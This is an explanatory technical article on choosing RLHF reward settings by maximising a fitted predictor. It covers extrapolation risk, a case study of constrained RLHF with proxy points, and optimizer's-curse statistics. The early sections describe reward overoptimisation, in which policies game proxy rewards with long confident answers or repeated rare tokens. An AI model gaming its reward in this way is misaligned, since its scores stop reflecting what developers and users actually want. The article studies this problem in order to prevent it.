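# Choosing a policy-training target by maximising a fitted predictor, and the risk of extrapolation

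## How a fitted predictor comes to set the training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of adjusting a language model after its initial training so that its answers suit people better. A developer has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers automatically and changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the model under training the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The scores are proxy rewards, measurable stand-ins for what the developer wants. Some come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Others are cruder, such as a formatting check or a length penalty.

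Training often uses several proxy rewards, and developers have to decide how much weight to give each one, how high to push it and when to stop. One way to decide is to do a few training runs with different settings, fit a model that predicts final quality from the settings, and train the final policy with the settings that have the highest predicted quality. If none of the runs used settings close to those, the prediction may be badly wrong.

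### Proxy rewards, evaluation rewards and overoptimisation

Developers judge the finished policy by a different score, the evaluation reward, which is more expensive to obtain or more trusted than the proxies. Ratings from the intended users would be the natural choice, but training involves too many answers for people to rate them all. Practitioners therefore optimise a cheaper substitute, such as a learned reward model or a language model acting as judge, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) explains. Fresh human labels can improve the substitute, but each round requires more annotations and another training run. Researchers who study the problem also use substitutes for human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion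 parameters on its labels. A gold model makes many evaluations affordable, but it only approximates human preferences.

As a policy is trained to increase a proxy reward, the evaluation reward may rise, level off and then fall. Training into the fall is overoptimisation, and the proxy-reward value where the fall begins (or the combination of values, if there are several proxies) is the proxy point. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the examples of long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and of policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but that reward doesn't quite measure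 the right thing.

To express how far training has moved a policy π from the starting model π₀, researchers usually report the KL divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The KL divergence between the policy and its starting model is zero when the two assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely have given. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, has a divergence of log n − (n−1)/n. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to reach the later decline, so the measure is poor for comparing methods, though good for comparing runs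 of one method. Many developers also subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to the starting model. In the same experiments, this penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early did, although the result may be sensitive to the details of the training set-up.

### Weights, target values and the amount of optimisation

A reward setting is a choice the developer makes about the proxy rewards. It may be a weight, a target value or an amount of optimisation, and the differences between these matter when a fitted curve peaks at a setting nobody has tried.

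With weights, the policy trains on a sum such as r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where the developer chooses w₁ and w₂. The developer can set any weights, but the policy may not respond as intended. When one reward is much easier to earn than another, the policy often maximises the easy one regardless of the weights, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO*. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of language models that write process models (formal descriptions of a workflow), reports that weighting failed completely to steer a Llama model and partly succeeded with a Qwen model. One reward weighted towards "pragmatic" quality raised that score by 0.023, but syntactic quality fell by 0.079.

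A target value is a score that the policy must reach on a proxy reward, such as an average of 0.8. The training algorithm puts more weight on that reward while the policy is below the target and less once the policy reaches it. Targets suit the problem of overoptimisation fairly well, because a proxy point is itself a proxy-reward value, so the developer can use it directly as the target. But a target may be unreachable. If two proxies conflict, as completeness and brevity do, there may be no policy that scores 0.8 on both. Liu and colleagues also describe an intermediate form, in which an answer earns the easy reward only if its score on a harder one reaches a threshold. If the policy almost never reaches the threshold, the easy reward is nearly always zero and provides almost no training signal.

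The amount of optimisation (the number of training steps, the KL divergence at which training stops, or the n in best-of-n) interacts with every other setting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tried to forecast how edits to a reward model would change the gap between proxy and gold reward. Over the first 30 training steps, their forecast put the edits in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.94). By step 200 the order had reversed for edits they had constructed for the experiment, though it held for real upgrades of the reward model. So the best weight for a short run is not reliably the best for a long one, and a developer who saves money by fitting a predictor to short runs risks choosing the wrong weight for a long run.

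### The procedure and its appeal

The procedure has four steps.

1. Make several training runs at different reward settings.
2. Record the proxy rewards and the evaluation reward of each run, at the end or at intervals along the way.
3. Fit a predictor, also called a surrogate: a function that estimates the evaluation reward at any given reward setting.
4. Find the predictor's argmax, the setting at which its estimate is highest, and train the final policy there. That setting is the operating point.

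The predictor's inputs affect where its data lie. If the inputs are weights, the developer decides which weights to try and can spread them out. If the inputs are the proxy rewards that the policies attained, the data lie wherever training took those policies. Fifty measurements from one run are then not fifty independent data points, because they lie on a single path and share the effects of any chance events in that run.

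In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues used the procedure to choose target values for two proxy rewards. In *MoDoMoDo* (2025), Liang, Qiu and colleagues used it to choose the proportions in which to mix training datasets, after judging a brute-force search "implausibly expensive". The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such methods for data mixtures and cautions that they come with no guarantee beyond the models and data sampled.

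Fitting a predictor is appealing because it can reduce the number of training runs, each of which takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues put one reinforcement-learning run at hundreds of GPU-hours and remark that teams test most reward-model edits on short runs or not at all. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports individual runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours with a model of 8 billion parameters, and 100,000 GPU-hours for its largest run. Suppose a developer has three weights to choose and wants to try five values of each. The full grid has 125 runs, which at 16,000 GPU-hours each comes to 2 million. A quadratic in three variables has ten coefficients, so ten well-placed runs (160,000 GPU-hours) determine it, and finding its peak takes negligible computing time. With only ten runs, however, the developer has no data left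 to check whether a quadratic was the right choice.

Predictions beyond the data can be accurate. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and the run followed the extended curve closely up to 100,000. But they were tracking one stable recipe along one variable, and an S-shaped curve levels off, so it has no peak to choose as a training target.

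Bayesian optimisation closely resembles the four-step procedure. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses it to choose the weights that spread a reward over the individual tokens of an answer. Its predictor is a Gaussian process, which gives an uncertainty for each estimate. The method evaluates each promising setting and refits the predictor before choosing the next. The four-step procedure instead uses the argmax directly in the final training run, so no later step would correct a bad prediction.

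### A worked example with three runs

Take a developer who gives a proxy reward for concise answers a weight of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in three runs. The evaluation rewards come out at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.66. Exactly one quadratic passes through the three points:

f(w) = 0.36 + 0.8w − 0.5w²

The first increase in weight raised evaluation reward by 0.10, and the next raised it by 0.06. A quadratic fitted to these results reduces the gain by another 0.04 with each step, so it predicts a gain of 0.02 from the step to 0.8 and a loss of 0.02 from the step to 1.0. The predicted evaluation reward peaks at 0.68 with a weight of 0.8, but nobody has trained a policy with a weight above 0.6.

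Now let the last score differ by 0.01 in either direction, which the random seed of a training run could easily bring about.

| Score at weight 0.6 | Argmax of the quadratic | Predicted evaluation reward there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.656 |
| 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.680 |
| 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.720 |

A total change of 0.02 in one measurement moves the recommended weight by 0.27, more than the distance between neighbouring runs. The same errors have little effect on predictions between the runs. An error of 0.01 in the last score changes the prediction by less than 0.004 at a weight of 0.5, but by 0.03 at 0.8, which is outside the range of the runs.

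The choice of curve likewise matters much more at some weights than at others. A curve that levels off towards 0.75 also passes exactly through the three original points. It agrees with the quadratic to within about 0.001 at a weight of 0.5, but at 1.0 it gives 0.72 where the quadratic gives 0.66. It has no peak, so its argmax is the largest weight the developer is willing to consider. A cubic through the same points can give 0.65 at 0.5 and then drop to 0.44 at 0.8, as would happen with overoptimisation. All three curves fit the data perfectly, so the developer cannot use the quality of the fit to choose among them.

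The support of a predictor is the region of settings that its training data cover well enough to constrain its predictions. Here it runs roughly from 0.2 to 0.6, and even there three runs constrain the curve only if it is fairly smooth. Predicting at a setting outside the support is extrapolation. This includes predictions in wide gaps between runs. With runs at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, for example, a prediction for 0.55 is an extrapolation although it lies within the tested range. Gaps are easier to miss with two proxy rewards. If some runs raise only the first reward and others raise only the second, each reward taken alone has a well-covered range, yet there may be no data on policies that score high on both.

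### Three ways for the choice to fail

An unsupported prediction fails because the data didn't show what happens at the chosen setting. The developer trains with a weight of 0.8, the run goes as planned, and the evaluation reward is 0.44 because the true curve was the one that drops. A run near 0.8 would have revealed the drop, but repeating the three original runs many times would only have measured their scores more precisely.

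Noise can make a prediction wrong even well inside the support. Suppose the developer tries twenty weights between 0.2 and 0.6, all with a true score of 0.60, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.01. The highest of the twenty measured scores will almost certainly be above 0.61. A developer who picks that weight expects more than 0.61 from the final policy and gets 0.60 on average. This overestimate is selection bias, also known as the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse, and repeated runs do help reduce it. In the three-run example, noise and extrapolation make each other worse. If the last score is 0.01 too high by chance, the predicted reward rises to 0.72 and the argmax moves to 0.97, so the highest of the three forecasts is also the farthest from the data.

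Choosing target values can fail in a way that choosing weights cannot, because a target may be unattainable. Suppose that 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in the example are proxy scores that three policies attained, and that 0.8 is the target for a fourth. The quadratic predicts an evaluation reward at 0.8 even if no policy can reach that score. If none can, the training algorithm keeps favouring that proxy at the expense of everything else, and the policy ends up at, say, 0.65. Its evaluation reward then does not test the prediction for 0.8. To notice this, the developer has to compare the attained proxy reward with the target, since a disappointing evaluation reward alone would not show that the target was missed. Moskovitz and colleagues encountered unattainable targets when a search method paired a very high score on one proxy with a very low score on the other.

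## A case study: proxy points in constrained RLHF

Moskovitz and colleagues introduced the term "proxy point" and a training method that aims for one. They recorded two proxy rewards and an evaluation reward during ten training runs, fitted a surface to the measurements, and located its highest point. They then trained a final policy to reach the two proxy-reward values at that point, a pair that none of the ten runs had reached. The final policy nevertheless scored well. The researchers published nearly every detail, so a reader can work out how far the data supported the target they chose.

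The study is early and small. A preprint came out in October 2023, and the final version appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The starting model was GPT-2, a 2019 model, and most runs took 8 to 10 hours on a single GPU.

### The task and its rewards

The policy read a snippet from DailyDialog, a dataset of transcribed conversations, and produced the next utterance. It received two proxy rewards. METEOR, a metric from machine translation, compares the policy's utterance with the one in the transcript by matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward uses a classifier that sorts utterances into categories such as informing, asking and directing. This reward is 1 if the two utterances fall into the same category and 0 otherwise, so an average intent score of 0.48 means that 48% of the policy's utterances matched.

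Moskovitz and colleagues built their evaluation reward from six other automatic metrics. Three of these (SacreBLEU, ROUGE-2 and BLEU) measure word overlap with the transcript. The rest are meant to capture diversity: two depend on how varied the policy's three-word sequences are, and one is the length of its longest output. The researchers rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and combined them:

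evaluation reward = ½ × (mean of the overlap metrics + mean of the diversity metrics)

They took the endpoints of the rescaling from the exploratory runs, so a score of 0.68 has a meaning only relative to those runs.

The researchers picked these metrics because heavy training on METEOR or on intent would eventually lower the average, and they state that they weren't trying to model human preferences. Their printed examples show that a reply can score well without making much sense. In one conversation, a doctor tells a patient with a sore throat, "I'll have to examine you." The highest-scoring reply, at 0.70, has the patient ask the doctor about a fever. Another policy's reply, in which the patient asks about "the most important step of your quest", scored 0.63. An artificial evaluation reward is good enough for testing a method that needs a peak to aim for. But because the researchers selected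 for a peak, a developer can't use their results to estimate how often a real evaluation has one.

### From ten runs to one target

Moskovitz and colleagues give the procedure as Algorithm 2 in the preprint and Algorithm 3 in the conference version. Its inputs are N proxy rewards r₁, …, r_N, the evaluation reward r*, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and a constrained one. It does the following, line by line.

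1. Start with an empty dataset.
2. For each proxy reward, train a policy on that reward alone. At K moments during the run, measure all N proxy rewards and the evaluation reward, and add these measurements to the dataset.
3. Fit a predictor f to the dataset by least squares.
4. Set the target θ* to the argmax of f over the proxy rewards.
5. Run the constrained algorithm with θ* as its target and return the resulting policy.

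The least-squares step picks, from some class of functions, the one that minimises

(1/NK) Σᵢ Σₖ [r*ᵢₖ − f(r₁,ᵢₖ, …, r_N,ᵢₖ)]²

where i numbers the runs and k the measurements within a run.

The researchers trained separate runs on intent and on METEOR using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, without the usual KL penalty. The evaluation reward rose and then fell for both rewards. The plots cover intent scores from about 0.44 to 0.50 for the intent runs, and METEOR scores from about 0.18 to 0.23 for the METEOR runs. The researchers used five random seeds for each reward, making ten runs, although the method strictly requires only two. With 20 measurements per run, they had 200 data points.

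Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a polynomial of degree 10, which can bend sharply and, away from the data, rise to values that no policy could score. To keep the argmax out of such regions, they estimated the density of the data across the intent–METEOR plane and masked the surface wherever the density was below 50 per square unit. They used kernel density estimation, which places a bell-shaped bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. They call the mask "purely heuristic" and expect that future work could improve on it greatly.

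They then looked for the maximum of the fitted surface in two ways. They ran a numerical optimiser within bounds derived from the density estimate, and they also computed the surface on a grid and took the highest plotted point. The two answers hardly differed, and they used the one from the grid, an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23. These values differ from the proxy points they had found for each reward on its own, which they attribute to the correlation between the two rewards. They also note that the maximum belongs to the fitted surface and that no individual run attained it.

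### How far the data supported the target

Taken alone, an intent score of 0.48 is well inside the range that the intent runs covered. The METEOR score of 0.23 is more doubtful because it is at the upper end of the plotted range of the METEOR runs. The evaluation reward in those runs started to fall before that end, so it was probably already falling at 0.23. The surface still peaks there because it predicts that a METEOR score of 0.23 goes with a high evaluation reward when the intent score is 0.48, a combination nobody had tested.

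A polynomial of total degree 10 in two variables has 66 coefficients, or 121 if each variable can separately go up to the tenth power. The 200 data points lie along only ten paths, all starting from the same model. The five runs on each reward probably follow similar paths. If so, the data determine the surface well along two groups of paths but poorly between them, where a target that scores high on both rewards is likely to be.

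Moskovitz and colleagues checked whether the surface depends on the number of measurements. They refitted it with 10 and then 5 measurements per run, and the global maximum stayed in the region where both rewards are high. This suggests that a developer could manage with fewer evaluations, but it is much weaker evidence about the location of the peak. All three fits used the same ten paths, so the refits add no information about the space between them. With 5 measurements per run, there are also only 50 data points for 66 coefficients, so infinitely many polynomials fit the data equally well, and the peak's position depends partly on which one the software returns.

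The mask restricts the search, but it may not have been strict enough to make up for this. The plotted surface spans 0.10 in intent and 0.17 in METEOR, an area of 0.017 square units. If the density estimate integrates to 1, as in standard software, data spread evenly over that area would have a density of about 59, so a cut-off of 50 hides every place with noticeably less than even coverage. The effect in practice depends on the width of the bumps, which the researchers don't give. They used the Python library SciPy for the optimisation, and with 200 points in two dimensions, its usual default would make each bump about 0.4 times as wide as the overall spread of the data. Bumps of that size could easily fill a gap between two neighbouring paths and leave the surface visible in the middle. Measuring one run more often also raises the estimated density around it, which makes the area look better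 supported although no new run has gone there.

The algorithm omits the mask. It sets the target by taking the argmax over all values of the proxy rewards, and only the appendix explains that the researchers searched the masked surface. Someone who implements the pseudocode as written, with a degree-10 polynomial, may well get a target far from all the data. Limiting each reward to the range seen in the runs would be a simpler safeguard, but it would still allow untested combinations of the two rewards.

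### Training a policy to hit the target

Once the developer has a target, they need a way to raise each proxy reward to a given value and hold it there. Maximising a fixed weighted sum of the rewards can't do this, because the policy always gains from increasing either reward further. Moskovitz and colleagues instead used constrained reinforcement learning, in which the policy maximises one quantity subject to conditions on others. They compared four versions of this method.

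| Method | What the policy is trained to do | Condition on the proxy rewards |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Minimise a weighted sum of squared distances from the targets | None beyond the objective |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | Each at least as high as its target |
| All-PPO | Maximise a weighted sum of the proxy rewards, with a limit on KL divergence | Each no higher than its target |
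| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | Each equal to its target |

ξ-PPO did best. Writing v₁ for the policy's average intent score and v₂ for its average METEOR score, its problem is to

minimise KL(π‖π₀) subject to v₁ = 0.48 and v₂ = 0.23.

The conditions matter, since without them the best solution would be to leave the starting model unchanged. To handle them, the algorithm gives each condition an adjustable weight, ξ₁ and ξ₂, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and works with the combined function

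L(π, ξ) = −KL(π‖π₀) + ξ₁(v₁ − 0.48) + ξ₂(v₂ − 0.23).

The algorithm updates the policy to increase L and the multipliers to decrease L. Suppose the policy's intent score is 0.40. The bracket after ξ₁ is then negative, so the algorithm lowers L by raising ξ₁, and intent counts for more in the next policy update. If intent later overshoots to 0.52, the bracket turns positive and ξ₁ falls. ξ₁ can fall below zero, and training then pushes the intent score down. In μ-PPO, the multipliers can't go below zero. Training stops rewarding intent once the policy reaches the target, but it doesn't push the score back down if the score drifts upwards as a side effect of other training.

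In practice the multipliers swing about, so the researchers squashed each one into the range from −1 to 1 with the function tanh. For two proxy rewards, the policy update gives them the weights tanh ξ₁ and tanh ξ₂ and gives closeness to the starting model the weight

2 − tanh ξ₁ − tanh ξ₂.

When the policy meets both targets and the multipliers are near zero, the closeness term has a weight of about 2. If the policy stays below both targets for a long time, both squashed multipliers approach 1 and the weight on closeness approaches 0. Targets that no policy can reach therefore gradually remove the term that keeps the policy near its starting model.

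Another weakness is that the final policy may not be close to a solution. Under idealised conditions, theory guarantees only that the policy and the multipliers, averaged over all of training, approach one. The policy at the last step may still be oscillating. The researchers report that the oscillations are worst for targets in the middle of a reward's range. A proxy point will often be there, below the highest attainable value.

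### Tests of the target

In the main comparison, every method trained for 128,000 steps with five seeds. ξ-PPO and μ-PPO achieved the highest evaluation rewards, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The researchers tried ten weightings of the two rewards for ordinary PPO and kept the best, which gave it a fair budget against the ten runs spent on finding the target. The two sides differed in their training algorithms as well as in whether they used a fitted argmax or the best setting tried. Ordinary PPO keeps its weights fixed, while ξ-PPO adjusts them continually, and the researchers suspect that this adjustment explains much of the advantage. PPO-SAT and All-PPO also used the proxy points but did worse, so knowing the target was evidently not enough to match the best results.

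In plots of the two proxy rewards during training, ξ-PPO reached approximately 0.48 on intent and 0.23 on METEOR. μ-PPO met both conditions but overshot the intent target, which may be why it finished slightly behind. All-PPO stayed below the targets. Policies can therefore roughly attain the chosen pair, which was far from certain in advance because none of the exploratory runs had done so.

Next they kept ξ-PPO and changed the targets. They lowered both by 10%, to about 0.43 and 0.21, and raised both by 10%, to about 0.53 and 0.25. With the lower targets, the evaluation reward rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With the higher targets, performance was worse, which the researchers attribute to training that ignored closeness to the starting model and pushed the proxy rewards past the point where they were useful. This tests the target better than the comparison with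 PPO did, because the algorithm stayed the same. But it covers only three pairs, all on a line along which both rewards rise or fall together. None trades one reward for the other, as a METEOR score of 0.21 with an intent score of 0.50 would. The higher pair also exceeds everything in the plots of the single-reward runs. If the policy couldn't reach it, the evaluation reward there remains unknown.

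The researchers also compared the joint target with the two proxy points they had read off the separate curves for intent and METEOR, and the joint target gave a higher evaluation reward. This is the study's most direct evidence on whether fitting a surface is worthwhile, because a developer could have chosen the alternative target from the same ten runs without fitting a surface. However, it is one comparison in one setting, and the result requires only that the surface moved the target in a good direction, not that it was right everywhere.

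The researchers also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each. ξ-PPO maintained its evaluation reward better than PPO did. But one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the normal training time, when its METEOR score fell below the target and its evaluation reward dropped.

### Searching without a surface

Ten exploratory runs take a lot of compute with a larger model, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find the target within a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead method, a search procedure from 1965 that uses measured values and needs no fitted curve. For two rewards, it keeps three target pairs, which form the corners of a triangle. The researchers use ξ-PPO to train the policy towards each corner in turn and measure the evaluation reward when the policy reaches it. The search then replaces the worst corner with its mirror image on the other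 side of the triangle. If the new corner is very good, the search goes further in that direction, and if it is poor, the triangle contracts.

A complete search took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten exploratory runs and a final one, and still reached a high evaluation reward. The search measures evaluation reward at every corner of the triangle, so it can't be misled by a fitted surface that is wrong where there is no data. However, it takes measurements only when the policy reaches a corner, so it missed regions of high evaluation reward that the policy sometimes passed through on the way.

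When the researchers chose the first triangle at random from the whole range of scores, the search ran into the unattainable targets mentioned earlier, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. The policy then often spent most of the run training towards one of them. They solved this by starting with pairs close to the untrained model's scores and allowing each pair at most one eighth of the training steps. If the policy hadn't reached the pair by then, they measured the evaluation reward at whatever scores it had. This saves time but introduces an error, because the search records an evaluation reward for a pair of scores that the policy never had. The two-phase algorithm has no step that would reveal an unreachable argmax before the final run.

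The search also gives some independent evidence about the surface. When the researchers drew its successive triangles over the contours of the predicted evaluation reward, the triangles moved uphill. One search ended at the surface's global maximum and another at a lower local maximum. The search did not use the surface, so the agreement suggests that the surface had roughly the right shape where the search went. As a caution about the whole study, the researchers note that the region of attainable pairs is small and that there is a moderate chance that even the first triangle contains a pair that works reasonably well.

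To test whether the search works with more rewards, they added BLEU as a third proxy and gave PPO fifteen tuning runs. The search did better than PPO while using a third as many training steps in total. But BLEU is one of the six metrics in their evaluation reward, and they don't mention changing that reward for this test. If they didn't change it, one of the proxies was also part of the evaluation reward, so overoptimisation was less of a danger than with an ordinary proxy.

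### What the good result establishes

Together, the tests show that a policy trained with ξ-PPO can approximately reach an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, and that it then has a higher evaluation reward than ξ-PPO policies trained towards the three other pairs. A developer who wanted a GPT-2 policy with a high evaluation reward would have been right to use this target. The final runs also served as a confirmation run, because they measured the evaluation reward where the surface had only predicted it.

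It is harder to say whether the prediction was accurate, because Moskovitz and colleagues don't report the predicted evaluation reward at the peak next to the measured one. Both appear in plots whose axes end at around 0.7, so a large error is unlikely. But the methods differ by only a few hundredths, so an error of 0.03 would matter and could go unnoticed. A poor predictor can still lead to a good outcome. If many attainable pairs work fairly well, it will often pick one of them, provided that something like the mask keeps it near the data.

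The final policy also differed from the policies that produced the data in a way the predictor couldn't represent. The exploratory runs had no KL penalty and moved freely away from the starting model, and their evaluation reward fell as the KL divergence grew. ξ-PPO limits the KL divergence, so a ξ-PPO policy with scores of 0.48 and 0.23 may well have a better evaluation reward than an unpenalised policy with the same scores would have had. If so, the surface predicted the reward for a different kind of policy from the one the researchers measured, and the training method accounts for some of the result.

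The five seeds don't help here because they repeat only the final training run, which shows how much its outcome varies for a fixed target. The researchers fitted the main surface and chose its peak only once. To learn how often the procedure chooses well, they would have had to repeat it several times with new exploratory runs, fitting a new surface and finding its peak each time. At 8 to 10 GPU-hours a run, each repetition of the exploratory phase would have taken at most about 100 GPU-hours, far less than it takes to train a current model.

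### The method with a learned reward model

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tried the constrained method on larger models, but without the fitted surface. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, they used it as one of five baselines for their own method. Their policy started as Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The evaluation reward came from an 8-billion-parameter gold model based on Llama 3. For the proxies, they trained three smaller reward models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels.

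The baseline, called CPPO (constrained PPO), is ξ-PPO with a single proxy reward. To set its target, the researchers trained PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted the proxy reward at which the gold reward began to fall in each run, and chose the most cautious of these values. The target was therefore a proxy reward that earlier runs had passed through, with the gold reward measured on both sides of it, rather than the argmax of a fitted predictor. Any later problems were not due to extrapolation along the proxy reward.

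CPPO kept the proxy reward near the target, as intended, but the gold reward kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to define where overoptimisation begins. They also report instability and attribute it to the Lagrange multipliers. Their own method lowers the estimated value of any token that is very improbable at that point in the answer, given the reward model's training data. It reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies. The comparison deserves some caution because Dai and colleagues implemented the baseline that their method was competing against, and they ran it with large batches and comparatively few training steps.

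Even so, the result exposes the earlier study's assumption that policies with the same proxy rewards are equally good. A predictor whose only inputs are proxy rewards gives one evaluation reward for each combination of them, but in the CPPO runs the gold reward moved while the proxy reward stayed almost constant. Additional exploratory runs near the target would improve a developer's estimate of the average evaluation reward there, but the final policy's reward could still be well above or below that average. To predict it more precisely, the predictor would need inputs that distinguish policies with the same proxy rewards, such as the KL divergence or the number of training steps.

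## Theory: why the predicted maximum tends to fall where the predictor is wrong

Moskovitz and colleagues' target worked well, although their ten exploratory runs gave little information about the region around it. A developer who uses the same procedure elsewhere may be less lucky, because searching for the highest prediction tends to select settings where the predictor overestimates.

Write f(x) for the true evaluation reward at a setting x and e(x) for the predictor's error there, so that the prediction is f(x) + e(x). Let x̂ be the argmax of the prediction and x* the setting that is truly best. The prediction at x̂ is at least as high as the prediction at x*, and rearranging this gives

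f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ e(x̂) − e(x*).

The left side is the evaluation reward the developer loses by training at x̂ instead of x*. If the loss is 0.1, the predictor must overrate x̂ relative to x* by at least 0.1. If the predictor's error never exceeds 0.01 in either direction, the loss is at most 0.02. This guarantee requires small errors everywhere in the search range, but the developer can check the error only where there are runs.

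### Selection bias with unequal errors

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the highest of several estimates is too high on average even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if an analyst repeated the analysis many times. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-line proof. Let alternative i have true value μᵢ and estimate Vᵢ, let c be the chosen alternative, and let b be the truly best one. Then

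V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The left inequality holds because no true value is above μ_b, and the right one holds because no estimate is above V_c. The last expression averages zero because b doesn't depend on the estimates and V_b is unbiased. The overestimate V_c − μ_c therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever noise can change the choice.

When all alternatives have the same true value and their errors are independent and normal, the average overestimate depends only on the number of alternatives and the standard deviation of the errors. The overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations for two alternatives, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten, according to Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reproduces.

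The bias is smaller when the true values differ clearly. Smith and Winkler simulated three alternatives with equally spaced true values, but their published results understated the bias because of an error, which they corrected in Smith and Winkler (2007). When the values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 rather than the published 0.22, and the analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The evaluation reward is almost flat near a peak, so settings there have similar true values and the bias is larger.

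The bias is smaller when the alternatives share errors. Suppose two alternatives are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks it. If the errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the bias disappears. A fitted curve's predictions for weights of 0.50 and 0.51 are wrong by almost the same amount, so searching a finer grid adds little bias, but its errors at distant settings can be nearly unrelated.

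If all errors are equally large, selection bias distorts the forecast more than the choice. A developer with no other information can't do better than pick the highest prediction. The choice gets worse when errors are larger at some settings than at others. For example, ten settings inside the support might have a true evaluation reward of 0 (an arbitrary reference level) and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while ten outside it have a true reward of −0.5 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. All errors are independent and normal with mean zero.

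The highest of the ten inside predictions averages 1.54 × 0.1 = 0.154. It varies little, so as an approximation one can treat it as fixed. For an outside setting to beat it, that setting's error must exceed 0.654, or 1.31 standard deviations. A normal error stays below that with probability 0.9046. The probability that at least one of the ten outside settings beats the inside ones is therefore about

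1 − 0.9046¹⁰ ≈ 0.63.

So in 63% of cases the developer trains at a setting that is 0.5 worse than every setting inside the support. The winning prediction in those cases averages about 0.44, so the chosen setting looks better than any inside the support. With thirty outside settings instead of ten, the probability rises to 95%. If the outside errors have a standard deviation of only 0.2, it drops below 1%. The probability depends on how large the errors are relative to how much worse the outside settings are.

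Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat estimates as noisy and combine them with prior expectations. With normal distributions, the corrected estimate is

m + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (prediction − m),

where m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the true values, and s is the standard deviation of the error at that setting. In the example, m = −0.25 and τ = 0.25. The correction multiplies the distance from m by 0.86 for inside settings and by only 0.2 for outside ones. An inside prediction of 0.154 becomes 0.10, and an outside prediction of 0.44 becomes −0.11. An outside setting would now need a prediction of about 1.5 to win, which is four standard deviations above its true reward.

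If the distributions are right, picking the highest corrected estimate leads to no disappointment on average. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst may have no way to know the distributions. This is a serious problem here because the correction depends on the size of the errors outside the support, which can't be learned from the runs inside it. A lower confidence bound, which subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from the prediction, depends on the same quantity.

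### How uncertainty grows away from the data

In ordinary regression, a formula gives the part of the error that comes from noise in the runs. Suppose a developer fits a straight line to n runs at settings x₁, …, xₙ, and each measured evaluation reward has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The standard error of the line at a setting x is

σ × √[1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²],

where x̄ is the average of the tested settings. The term 1/n reflects uncertainty about the overall height of the line. The other term reflects uncertainty about its slope, which does more damage the farther x is from the middle of the data.

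Take 11 runs at evenly spaced settings from −1 to 1. Their average is 0 and the sum of squares is 4.4. The standard error is then

- at x = 0: σ × √(1/11) = 0.30σ
- at x = 1: σ × √(1/11 + 1/4.4) = 0.56σ
- at x = 2: σ × √(1/11 + 4/4.4) = 1.0σ

For curves with more terms, let φ(x) be the list of terms at x, such as (1, x, x²) for a quadratic, and let X be the matrix with one such row for each run. The general formula is

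variance at x = σ² φ(x)ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹φ(x).

The measured rewards don't appear in this formula, so before doing any training, a developer can compute how precisely a planned set of runs would determine the curve at each setting. The standard errors below are for the same 11 runs and are given as multiples of σ.

| Fitted curve | At x = 0 | At x = 1 | At x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
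| Quadratic | 0.46 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Cubic | 0.46 | 0.89 | 10.9 |

To find a peak, a developer needs a curve that can bend, but at x = 2 the quadratic's prediction is three times as uncertain as the line's, and the cubic's is eleven times as uncertain as the line's.

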